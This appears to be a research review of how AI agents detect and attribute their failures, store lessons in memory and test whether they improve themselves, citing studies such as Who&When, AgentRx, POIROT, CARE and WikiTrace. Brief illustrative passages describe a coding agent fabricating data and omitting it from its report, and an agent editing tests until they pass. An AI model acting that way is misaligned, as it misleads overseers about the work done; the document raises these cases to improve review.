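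Some failures leave almost no trace in the transcript. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up and politely handing the customer to a person. Some successful runs ended the same way, because success depended on the state of a database, not on the conversation. A small open model that read the transcripts labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence scores distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance.

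A monitor that read the agent's internal activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.79. It compared each step with the same agent's successful runs and flagged unusual ones. But even a reasonably good detector gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose it flags 10% of good runs and about 63% of bad ones, roughly what Naagarajan and Streif's results imply. If 50 runs in 1,000 fail, it raises 95 false alarms and catches about 32 failures, so a quarter of its alerts are correct. If only 10 runs fail, only 6% of its alerts are correct. So as an agent improves, its remaining failures become harder to pick out.

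### Finding the decisive step

Once an agent knows that a run failed, it has to work out why. Suppose a coding agent misreads a test result at step 12, edits the wrong file at step 20, and runs out of time at step 60. The run ended because time ran out, but a useful fix would address the misreading at step 12. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the step that caused a failure.

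*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced *Who&When*, the dataset that started much of this work. The dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which a model identifies the marked step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the responsible agent. Agent accuracy is more lenient because one agent may take many steps.

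According to *StepFinder* (2026), the original study tried three ways of prompting a model. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. Naagarajan and Streif report that the resulting step accuracies were 25.5% and 8.8% on the dataset's two parts. The best published methods have since reached 52% and 28%.

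In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to help the model by first checking the transcript for contradictions. Their system derives rules from the available tools, any written policy and the earlier steps of the run, then tests each step against them. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirts are available, the system checks that number against a count of the shirts in the tool's reply. A judge then receives the transcript and the list of broken rules, and names the first failure from which the agent never recovered.

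They tested it on 170 failed runs. People needed over 20 minutes per run to label these by hand.

| Source of the failed runs | Runs | *Who&When* method | Plain judge | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 18.8% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 64.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Earlier collections of failures | 45 | 32.6% | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The percentages are step accuracies. Much of AgentRx's advantage over the older method comes from the plain judge, which read the transcript without the list of broken rules. On the Flash runs, AgentRx improved on the plain judge by only 2.3 points, or about one run. Its figures are also somewhat inflated, because each row uses whichever version of the system did best on those runs. The clearest gain is in customer service, where the rules helped the judge notice claims that contradicted the tools'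 replies.

The rules can also draw attention to a symptom instead of its cause. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and made plans that depended on the file. Much later, a safety filter blocked one of its actions, and the system attributed the failure to the filter rather than to the agent's earlier mistake.

### Asking every agent involved

When several agents share a task, each can review the part it knows best. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), every agent wrote a report on its own and the others' behavior, then voted privately on which component had caused the failure. In the full version, the agents also read each other's reports and questioned each other before voting.

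On 121 *Who&When* cases, the full version identified the responsible agent 57.9% of the time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 30.6% for a single judge using the same model. With two other models, the gains were about 13 and 14 percentage points. The benefit came from the independent reports. The method beat the single judge in all nine combinations of model and test without the discussion, but in only eight when the discussion was included.

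Discussion lowered accuracy the most in a simulated trading firm with 12 agents. The researchers planted one fault in each session, which also contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from the future. With DeepSeek, independent votes identified the planted fault in about 85% of sessions. When the agents read each other's reports before voting, accuracy fell to about 36%, below the single judge's 54%. Many agents had mentioned the odd data, so the others added the analyst who used it to their suspects. After sharing, 55% of the votes were unanimous, up from none.

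An agent that asks several copies of itself to review a run should therefore collect their verdicts before letting them confer. The size of POIROT's advantage over a single judge is less certain, because its vote-counting step used the true number of faulty components, while the single judge's answer was scored as given. POIROT's committee also used far more computation than the single judge.

### Why agreement with a label can mislead

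All these scores treat a person's or a program's label as the right answer, but sometimes there is no right answer. For example, when an agent gives up on a task it could still finish, no single step has made success impossible. In such cases, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

On three sets of customer-service failures that Canale and Soulis built, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. They cite this range as a finding about existing test suites, but it applies only to their three sets, which contain many runs in which the agent gave up. On the two parts of *Who&When*, the best rule of this kind scores 12% and 16%. Even so, the original study scored 8.8% on the harder part, below the 12% from always naming the last step.

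Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs in a fresh copy of the database to look for a turning point, the first action after which the correct steps could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On failures with a turning point, always naming the last step as the turning point did little better than chance.

In another of their tests, a model judge matched the labels on 41% of one set of failures. Its score rose to 85% when the researchers defined the decisive step as the point of giving up. The judge had mostly been looking for an earlier cause, which may be more useful to an agent trying to improve.

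### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis judge a correction by experiment rather than by whether it changes the step labeled as the cause of the failure. A model reads a failed run and proposes a different action at one step. The researchers restore the simulated shop to its exact state before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue alone. If the agent now completes the task, the correction worked.

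Agents behave somewhat randomly, however, so a run may succeed the second time without any help. Each correction therefore has a placebo, in which the researchers restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue. They run both versions five times and calculate

causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo

In one run, an agent handled a late-delivery complaint but sent an incomplete email. Here are three of the corrections that models proposed:

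| Correction | Successes after the correction | Successes after the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

Without the placebo, the new refund would have seemed to have no effect, when it actually made things worse. Labeling a single step as the error would also have missed either step 34 or step 43, although changing either one could rescue the run. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a diagnosis could seem to repair that share of failures without changing anything.

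Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest on causal repair, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku reached 47.4 points when it could reason for longer. All 13 models were unable to repair the same five failures, perhaps because some runs contain several independent mistakes and each model could change only one action.

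Agreement with other models predicted these results poorly. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Making GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time lowered its causal repair from 45.2 points to 28.1.

These models knew that the run had failed and could read all of it. The live supervisors had neither advantage. Four models tried both roles, so their results show whether explaining failures goes with preventing them:

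| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair during the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only Sol shows a statistically significant gap between explaining failures and preventing them. In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, Sol made the agent read something, such as an order, and it tended to do so early. The agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models show no significant gap, though 62 runs may be too few to detect a modest one. All the runs come from one simulated shop, so the two skills may differ more in other kinds of work.

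Replay works only if the agent can restore its environment exactly. This is easy for a coding agent that works in a copy of a repository, but usually impossible for an agent that has just emailed a customer. Replay also tests a diagnosis on only one run. If a correction fixes one refund case, that does not show that a general rule, such as rereading every order before paying, would help in other cases.

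### Deciding what to repair

An agent reviewing its work may correctly trace an error to something other than its own decisions. If a refund tool returns the wrong balance, the agent will refund the wrong amount. Training the model to distrust the tool would hide the fault and cause new errors once an engineer fixed the tool.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts failures by cause before changing anything. It supports a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own that would keep learning from its mistakes. An outside frontier model reviews the conversations, because Jiang and colleagues expect that a model would reinforce its errors if it diagnosed its own failures.

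The reviewer sees the conversation, the tool results, the state of the order and the company's policy, but not which model version produced the conversation or whether another system has already marked it as bad. A second reviewer challenges each suspected failure. If there isn't enough evidence, the case remains inconclusive and is not used for training.

The system then sends each confirmed failure to the right place:

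| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The model's decision | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| Instructions or company policy | Revise them |
| A tool, the scaffold or the routing of requests | Repair the software |
| The judge | Recalibrate it and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Restore the service and record no verdict |

Where possible, the system reruns the case, changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If it still cannot isolate the cause, it records the cause as unknown. If the model is at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first bad decision and writes a correction using only the information available to the model at that point. Suppose a tool reported only that a courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still cooking it. The correction can remove that claim but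 cannot add a status that arrived later.

Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The same inspection procedure chose the failures for training and scored the new versions, though on separate cases, so the model may have learned what that procedure detects. In a simulation that checks the agent's actions, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

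The best outside evidence is customer satisfaction, which went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. The model clearly got better at its job, but it is harder to say how much sorting the failures contributed, because Jiang and colleagues did not run the loop without the sorting step. They did compare several ways of training on the corrections.

### What the record leaves out

An agent reviewing its own work can use only what the record contains. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even a detailed log may lack the evidence for a diagnosis. A log may list every tool call without the reply, or record the reply but not the permissions that caused it. An agent that finds no cause in such a log should record the cause as unknown.

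An agent's own report can leave things out too. Suppose a coding agent cannot find a data file, makes up some numbers so that its program runs, and does not mention this in its final report. A reviewer that reads only the report will miss the problem, but one that reads the full transcript can compare the report with the error message. Steps the agent never took are harder to notice. In Canale and Soulis's study, 17 of the 33 failures that involved images came from runs in which the agent never opened an image. To spot this, a reviewer has to know that the images existed and mattered, so it needs the task's materials and final state as well as the transcript.

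### Comparing reviews of two versions

Transcripts can show changes in an agent's behavior that its score doesn't reflect. Two versions of a coding agent may both score 60 out of 100, even though one fixes the bugs and the other sometimes edits the tests until they pass. A transcript can also show that the agent never used a new tool, or that it found the right answer and then overwrote it. These details suggest what to change next, and some agents save them as lessons for later tasks.

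But a review of the new version alone cannot show that anything has changed. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 100 tasks, 20 of them because it misread a tool's reply. The new version, rewritten to fix this, fails 30 of the same tasks, 15 of them for that reason. A reviewer who sees only the new version's failures will find that misreading causes half of them, and may conclude that the rewrite did not work. Misreading's share of failures did grow, from 40% to 50%, but the number of failures it caused fell from 20 to 15, which could still be luck.

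The agent should therefore answer the same questions about transcripts from both versions on the same tasks, and count the answers over all tasks. If it reviewed only the failures, it would miss right answers reached by a bad method. It can then apply the paired test described earlier to the tasks where only one version made the mistake.

Ideally, the reviewer should not know which version produced each transcript, since it may look harder for progress in the new one. Removing the version number may not be enough if the rewrite also changed the format of the log or the agent's style. Converting both sets of transcripts to one format helps. The agent can also ask the reviewer to guess which version is newer. If the guesses are much better than chance, the reviewer could still tell the versions apart.

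Reviews of the same transcript also vary from one reading to the next. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed Canale and Soulis's 62 failures twice with the same prompt, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. An agent that compares new verdicts on the candidate with a single set of old verdicts on the incumbent could mistake this variation for a change in its own behavior. It should review the old transcripts again, mixed with the new ones, and review at least some transcripts twice to see how often its verdicts change.

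## Do stored reflections make an agent better, and how would it know?

Once an agent has worked out why a run failed, it can write the lesson down and read it before later tasks. Even a true lesson may not make the agent better, because the agent may not notice when it applies, and other notes that are wrong or out of date may hurt more than the lesson helps.

### From a run to a written lesson

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced a simple version of this method in *Reflexion* (2023). An agent attempts a task and finds out whether it succeeded. If it failed, a language model reads the transcript and writes a short note about what went wrong. The agent reads the note before trying the same task again.

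An agent that succeeds on a second attempt after storing a reflection might have succeeded without it. In Canale and Soulis's placebo runs, agents that had failed once succeeded 27.7% of the time when they continued from a random step. To tell whether the reflection helped, one has to compare retries that use it with retries that don't.

Later systems carry lessons over to different tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) describes an agent that maintains a playbook of strategies and warnings. After each task, a model is given one prompt to draw lessons from the attempt and another to add them to the playbook as separate entries instead of rewriting the whole document.

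Anthropic turned the idea into a product called "dreaming" in May 2026. As Anthropic's *Dreams* explains, a dream reads an agent's existing notes and up to 100 transcripts, then writes a new set of notes. It merges duplicates, adds patterns it finds across sessions, and replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. The latest value is usually right when the facts have changed, such as when a server gets a new address. But if the agent misread something in its most recent session, a dream could replace a correct note with a wrong one. A dream never alters the old notes, so a customer can read the new ones and discard them. The documentation doesn't describe any test of whether the agent works better with the new notes.

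The largest performance claim comes from a customer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which uses the agents for legal drafting. The post does not explain how Harvey ran the tests.

Dreaming also helped in a smaller example. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) described experiments in which Claude played Pokémon Red, and InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) recounts one of them. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building near a cave, so it kept misjudging where it was and retracing the same route. Because the original record of the game still existed, a dream could compare the note with it and correct the mistake. Claude then got through the cave and reached the next city, while a version with the uncorrected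 notes never did.

### When an agent keeps rewriting its lessons

Many memory systems are designed to update their lessons after every task, on the assumption that updates do no harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They compared lessons written in one pass over a whole collection of past runs with lessons that a model revised batch by batch, as a working agent would.

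One experiment used 19 grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them, so any bad lessons could not be due to mistaken attempts. With lessons from a single pass, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 puzzles, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. When it revised its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the same 19 (52.6%) by the tenth round.

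Part of such a fall could be luck, because puzzles chosen for a perfect score can only get worse. A larger repeat gives a better estimate of the damage. It uses 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 can solve without memory at least some of the time, and ten complete runs:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 5.4 points | 33 of 33 |
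| Lessons after one pass through the stream | 55.1% | 4.9 | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 5.3 | 20 of 33 |

The first drop, of 3.4 points, could easily be chance. The drop of 20 points after ten passes is too large to be chance, at more than eight times its standard error. The last column is harder to interpret because the baseline of 33 out of 33 probably reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles, and ten new runs without memory might miss a few of them too.

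Memory often helped at first and later did harm. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent solved 10 of 50 held-out shopping tasks without memory. It solved 32 with lessons from eight past runs, but only 10 with lessons from 128 runs. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 memory updates and then declined until the experiment ended at 100 updates, whatever the memory's size limit.

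Zhang and colleagues also let stronger agents manage their own memory. The agents could inspect, revise and delete their notes as they saw fit while working through 400 steps of the grid puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Highest score with memory | After 400 steps | Final change from no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | −10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | +8 |
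| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | −10 |

Every agent's score fell from its peak, but the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so some decline would appear even if the memory had stopped changing. The last column avoids this problem by comparing each final score with the score without memory, and its results are more mixed. The paper describes every model as ending at or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above. If each score comes from 50 puzzles, as in the study's related experiments, a ten-point change is five puzzles and could be noise for any one model. The results give no sign that 400 steps of note-taking improved these agents on average.

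The length of the notes does not seem to cause the decline, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. Automatic prompt optimization recovered part of the lost accuracy with instructions for the agent to distrust its memory.

### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues traced the decline to three causes. One is that the model combines experiences that do not belong together. Their puzzle stream contains six types of problem, and when the model had to write lessons at every step, it often merged different types into a single lesson. When it could choose what to store, it eventually kept examples of all six, although this took 71 steps.

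Rewriting a lesson can also remove the conditions under which it holds. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, some tasks ask the agent to put an object somewhere, while others ask it to clean the object first. If a lesson from the simpler task is shortened until it seems to cover both, it leads the agent to skip the cleaning. Over a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers found that a single memory updated after each task accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast as memories written separately for each task, according to a model judge's count.

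The third cause is overfitting. When the stream contained only one kind of puzzle, the lessons became descriptions of particular examples. The agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

To find out which part of an update does the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricted how it could change its notes:

| What each update could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
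|---|---|
| Add and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw transcripts | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting lessons the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest that the influence of old lessons on new ones matters at least as much. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. If an early lesson misdescribes a type of puzzle, the model may interpret the next examples to fit it, which spreads the mistake even if the original lesson is never edited. Deleting lessons helped, which suggests that an agent should be more willing to delete lessons than to rewrite them.

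### Raw records as the thing to beat

The last row of that table raises an awkward question for any system that writes lessons. If an agent does better by rereading its old transcripts, the work of summarizing them has made it worse. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on ALFWorld with ACE and two other methods, Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past runs into reusable procedures, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running page of tips. The figures are success rates:

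| Model | No memory | Raw transcripts | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 mini gained 25 points over no memory when it used ACE, but it gained 36 points when it used the transcripts that ACE had summarized. Comparing ACE only with no memory would therefore have made it look like a success. ACE did better than raw records for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. The model scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of raw records.

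The researchers acknowledge that an agent can't rely on raw transcripts alone. An agent that works for a year will collect far more than it can read before each task, so it will have to select or summarize. But their results are evidence against forcing it to summarize after every task and discard the transcripts.

### Lessons that keep their sources

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a memory system that makes lessons work much better. WikiTrace processes each past run separately and writes at most three lessons from it, along with a summary of why it succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to that summary and to the full transcript. The agent reads all the lessons before a new task and is prompted to open the linked record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

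The researchers tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld, with a DeepSeek model. They counted tasks lost as well as tasks won. For each task, they took the majority result of three runs without memory as the reference, and calculated

gain = the probability of success with memory, given failure without it

regression = the probability of failure with memory, given success without it

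An average score combines the two, so it can rise while the agent loses the ability to do things it used to do.

| Method | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% when rerun |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

WikiTrace gained 10.7 points over no memory, while three earlier methods gained between 0.8 and 2.2. Regression, the share of old successes that the agent loses, fell from 6.5% to 4.5% when the lessons included links to the source runs. Both agents had the same lessons, so the links account for the fall. An agent with no memory fails 9.7% of the tasks it usually solves, simply because its behavior varies, so a 6.5% loss is not evidence that memory broke anything. The lessons made the agent steadier with or without the links.

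Memory still caused some failures. The researchers collected 355 cases, across all the memory methods, in which an agent failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model judge attributed 52% of these failures to a note the agent had followed. Most often the note was wrong. For example, one rule was that a household task ends once the object is beside a lit lamp, but the run that the rule was drawn from contradicts it. In other cases the note was correct but did not apply, or the agent misused it. The judge found no connection to memory in the remaining 48%.

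The links may not explain all of WikiTrace's advantage over unlinked lessons. Its prompt also includes instructions on when to doubt a lesson, which the other agent didn't receive. In the three text simulations, WikiTrace scored higher even in runs where the agent never opened a record, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the benchmark and task difficulty. In those runs the agent reported relying on 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instructions may have made it more selective.

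These results fit Zhang and colleagues' better than they first appear to. WikiTrace writes its memory once and never revises it, and no lesson can influence how another is written. This closely resembles the best lesson-writing condition in the puzzle experiment. Lee and colleagues show that an agent can benefit from written lessons, but not that the benefit would survive months of updates. They also did not test an agent with only the raw transcripts, so their experiment cannot show whether the lessons add anything to the transcripts they came from.

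### Instructions that an agent writes for itself

A skill is a more formal kind of note, a folder of instructions and sometimes code that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of skills, tests whether agents can write their own. One session writes the skills, and a fresh agent that can't see that session's reasoning uses them. It reports that self-written skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in three setups, while skills prepared by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives an average loss of only 1.3 points for self-written skills on the same benchmark, probably from an earlier version.

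*FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, found that skills agents wrote for themselves usually did not help on a single attempt. Writing the skill used some of the agent's 12 turns, and nothing checked the instructions before the agent relied on them. The benchmark did not examine whether skills would help if the agent could test and correct them over many tasks.

Other studies suggest that stored reflections can make an agent better. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that improves skills automatically and scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote without this process. *SkillGen* (2026) tests each skill on a separate set of practice tasks, decides whether to use it, and only then measures accuracy on held-out tasks with and without the skill. Average accuracy rose for all eight agents,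 by 3.3 to 10.1 points.

Agents in these studies did badly with untested instructions and well with instructions that had passed a trial, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate testing as the cause. A rule that an agent has just written is also untested, even if it seems plausible.

### Did a better answer come from experience?

If an agent with a memory does better on its eighth day than on its first, it may have learned something, or it may have drawn on knowledge that its model already had. In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking an agent to show where it had learned each answer.

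Their agent played *Outer Wilds*, a video game about exploring a small solar system. The sun explodes after about 22 minutes and everything resets, so only knowledge carries over. After each of eight loops, the researchers asked the agent 164 questions about the game's world. The agent had to cite the moment in its own recorded play that supported each answer, including its position at the time. A program checked that the cited moment and position matched the recording, and two model judges decided whether the evidence supported the answer.

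With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, the agent's correct answers rose from 24 to 44, or from 14.6% to 26.8%. The number it could support rose by only about half as much, from 18 or 19 to between 26 and 30, depending on the judge. It could not support any of its three correct answers about timing.

When an answer is judged unsupported, the model may have read it in training, since *Outer Wilds* came out in 2019, or the agent may have learned it in the game and cited the wrong moment. The judges also had no pictures of the game's characters and objects, so they could have rejected good evidence that did not include a name. A supported answer may not show that the agent learned from the game either, because the model could have already known the answer and then found a scene to match it. Each condition was run only once, so the figures describe these runs and not agents in general.

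The agent also became more willing to answer. It attempted 27 questions after the first loop and 48 after the eighth, and nearly all of its attempts were correct both times. Some of the increase in correct answers could come from questions it would have declined earlier. Testing the model on the same questions with an empty memory, and requiring an answer to each, would show how much it knew before it played.

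*PAST-Bench* includes this kind of control. It runs personal agents through 26 scenarios under matched conditions, with stored experience turned on and off, and also looks for evidence that the agents saved, retrieved and updated the relevant information. Stored experience improved performance, but unevenly, and agents with the same overall gain differed in how much evidence connected that gain to their memory.

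Practice alone does not guarantee that an agent will improve. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that AI systems showed little sign of improvement when they played a complex board game repeatedly.

### Why a growing notebook is not progress

Notes are the easiest thing for an agent to count, and their number will nearly always go up. In AstronautBench, the agent's memory grew from 618 records after the third loop to 1,046 after the eighth. Over those five loops, it uncovered no new entries in the game's rumor log, which tracks what a player has heard about the world, but it did reach 13 more places and answer 10 more questions correctly. The record count alone could not show that the agent was improving in some areas and stuck in another.

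The number of records grew partly because the agent added another one whenever it saw a known fact again. The 1,046 records described only about 40 things. Repeated observations can strengthen the evidence for a fact without adding new facts. The agent was also supposed to write a special record whenever two notes conflicted, but it never did. Either its notes contained no contradictions or it failed to notice them, and we can't tell which from the number of records.

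After about 10,000 steps in the Pokémon experiments, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files and won one of the game's badges, while Claude Fable 5 had 10 files and four badges, according to InternetUA. This shows that an agent can keep many notes and still play poorly. It does not prove that short notes are better, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have done better with either set of notes. The content of the notes also matters. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that agents benefited less from memory when Anthropic's researchers told them to record only their failures.

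### A test with and without memory

An agent can measure the value of its lessons by attempting the same tasks with no memory, with the raw records, and with the lessons. The budget should be the same each time, and reading the records or lessons has to count toward it. The agent should also stop updating its memory during the test, because otherwise the order of the tasks would affect the result.

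Here is an invented example with 200 new tasks. A first run without memory solved 120 of them, and the table compares four later runs with that one:

| Condition | Tasks won | Tasks lost | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, run again | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Raw records | 26 | 10 | 136 |
| Lessons | 30 | 22 | 128 |
| Lessons linked to records | 34 | 11 | 143 |

An agent that compared its total with lessons to its total without memory would conclude that the lessons had gained it eight tasks. By the sign test described earlier, 30 wins against 22 losses would happen about one time in six if the lessons were useless. The raw records did better, with 26 wins and 10 losses, which would happen by luck about six times in a thousand. In this example the agent's experience is clearly valuable, but summarizing it as lessons has not been shown to help.

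The repeated run without memory shows how many losses to expect from chance. It lost 12 tasks, so the notes may have caused about ten of the 22 losses in the run with lessons. The agent can check which notes it followed in the lost tasks, remove a suspect note, and run the tasks again. Zhang and colleagues did this with a WebShop memory and found that deleting one procedure raised the success rate, because the procedure had kept the agent paging through results when the agent should have pressed the buy button. However, each deletion adds another comparison on the same tasks, with the risks of reuse described earlier.

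The agent needs to test itself on new tasks, which contributed nothing to its memory, to see whether its lessons apply beyond the cases that produced them. It also needs to repeat old tasks to check whether it has lost any abilities. Success on old tasks alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the notes may contain the answers. In the overfitting experiment, an agent that tested itself only on exact repeats would have seen stable scores while it was losing the ability to solve close variations.

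One test at the start is not enough either, because the WebShop memory was very useful after eight runs and useless after 128. An agent can save a copy of its notes at intervals and test each copy on the same tasks. If it goes back to the copy with the highest score, it should test that copy again on fresh tasks, because the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate (the winner's curse).

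Products already have most of the parts for such a test. Anthropic's "dreams" feature leaves the old notes in place, so a customer can run the same tasks with the old notes, the new notes and no notes before choosing. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session each note came from, which would help trace a failed task to the run that produced the bad advice.

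## How could an agent tell that it has become better at improving itself?

An agent that gets better at its tasks does not necessarily get better at improving itself, because the two jobs need different skills. A coding agent usually fixes a problem that someone else has described, and tests show when it has finished. To improve itself, it has to work out which of its weaknesses matters most and design a change that will help on tasks it has never seen. A new tool that runs tests automatically could raise its score on bug fixing without making it better at choosing what to change next.

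The agent also can't tell from its score history alone whether it has become better at improving itself. Suppose its success rate rises from 20% to 50% in the first ten rounds and from 50% to 60% in the next ten. The gains have shrunk, but the improver may still have got better if the remaining tasks are much harder. If the gains had grown instead, an unchanged improver might have found an easy flaw to fix.

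### Why the loop's own record cannot answer the question

Chen and colleagues prove that in some loops no amount of this history can show whether the agent has become better at improving itself. Let I be the agent's improver and s be the rest of the agent, such as its tools, notes and prompts. Let g(s, I) be the average audited gain when I works on s with a fixed budget. A later improver I′ is better than an earlier improver I for the same s if g(s, I′) is greater than g(s, I).

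Suppose the agent's state determines its improver, which Chen and colleagues write as I = φ(s). This is close to what happens when a loop changes its improver only through edits it makes and keeps. Each version of the agent is then paired with only one improver, so we can observe g(s, φ(s)) from the run but not g(s, I) for any other I.

The proof constructs an imaginary world in which the improver makes no difference. In that world, every improver gets the same results from agent s as φ(s) gets in the real world. The two worlds differ only in pairings that never occur in the loop, so they produce identical records, and an agent cannot tell from its records which world it is in. Rerunning the loop from other starting points does not help, since each new version is still paired only with its own improver.

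Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero:

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | gains 0.1 | never tried |
| Agent B | never tried | gains 0.8 |

In this example, any improver would gain 0.1 from agent A and 0.8 from agent B, so the two improvers are equally good. The later one seems better by 0.7 only because it was given B. Agent A might score zero because it cannot solve the problems, while B might score zero because it solves most of them but saves its answers in the wrong folder. Any improver that reads the error message can fix B.

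The record fits the opposite explanation equally well, that the whole difference comes from the improver. Perhaps the later improver would also gain 0.8 from A, and the earlier one only 0.1 from B. Choosing two agents with equal scores does not remove the ambiguity, because one agent's failures may be easier to repair than the other's.

The result depends on each version of the agent having exactly one improver. If a loop changes its improver partly at random, different improvers may be applied to the same version across several runs, and the records can then provide some evidence about which works better. A well-founded assumption about how gains depend on the agent would also help. Otherwise, someone has to run experiments to fill in the empty cells of the table.

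### How to run a swap test

A swap test takes two improvers from different points in a run and gives them the same agent to work on:

1. Save the earlier and the later improver, each with only what it needs to propose changes.
2. Make two identical copies of a starting agent.
3. Give each improver one copy and the same budget of model calls, test runs and time.
4. Audit the two resulting agents on held-out tasks, with a grader that does not share the errors of the one that guided the search.
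5. Repeat the whole procedure several times, and compare the average gains.

The first two steps are easy to get wrong. A system called SwarmRSI passed its accumulated research state on to new tasks, but that state contained pieces of solutions, which could have accounted for part of its advantage. Another system, Hyperagents, moved its improver to new work together with the agent the improver had been editing. Chen and colleagues excluded both comparisons from their count of swap tests because the starting points differed in more than the improver.

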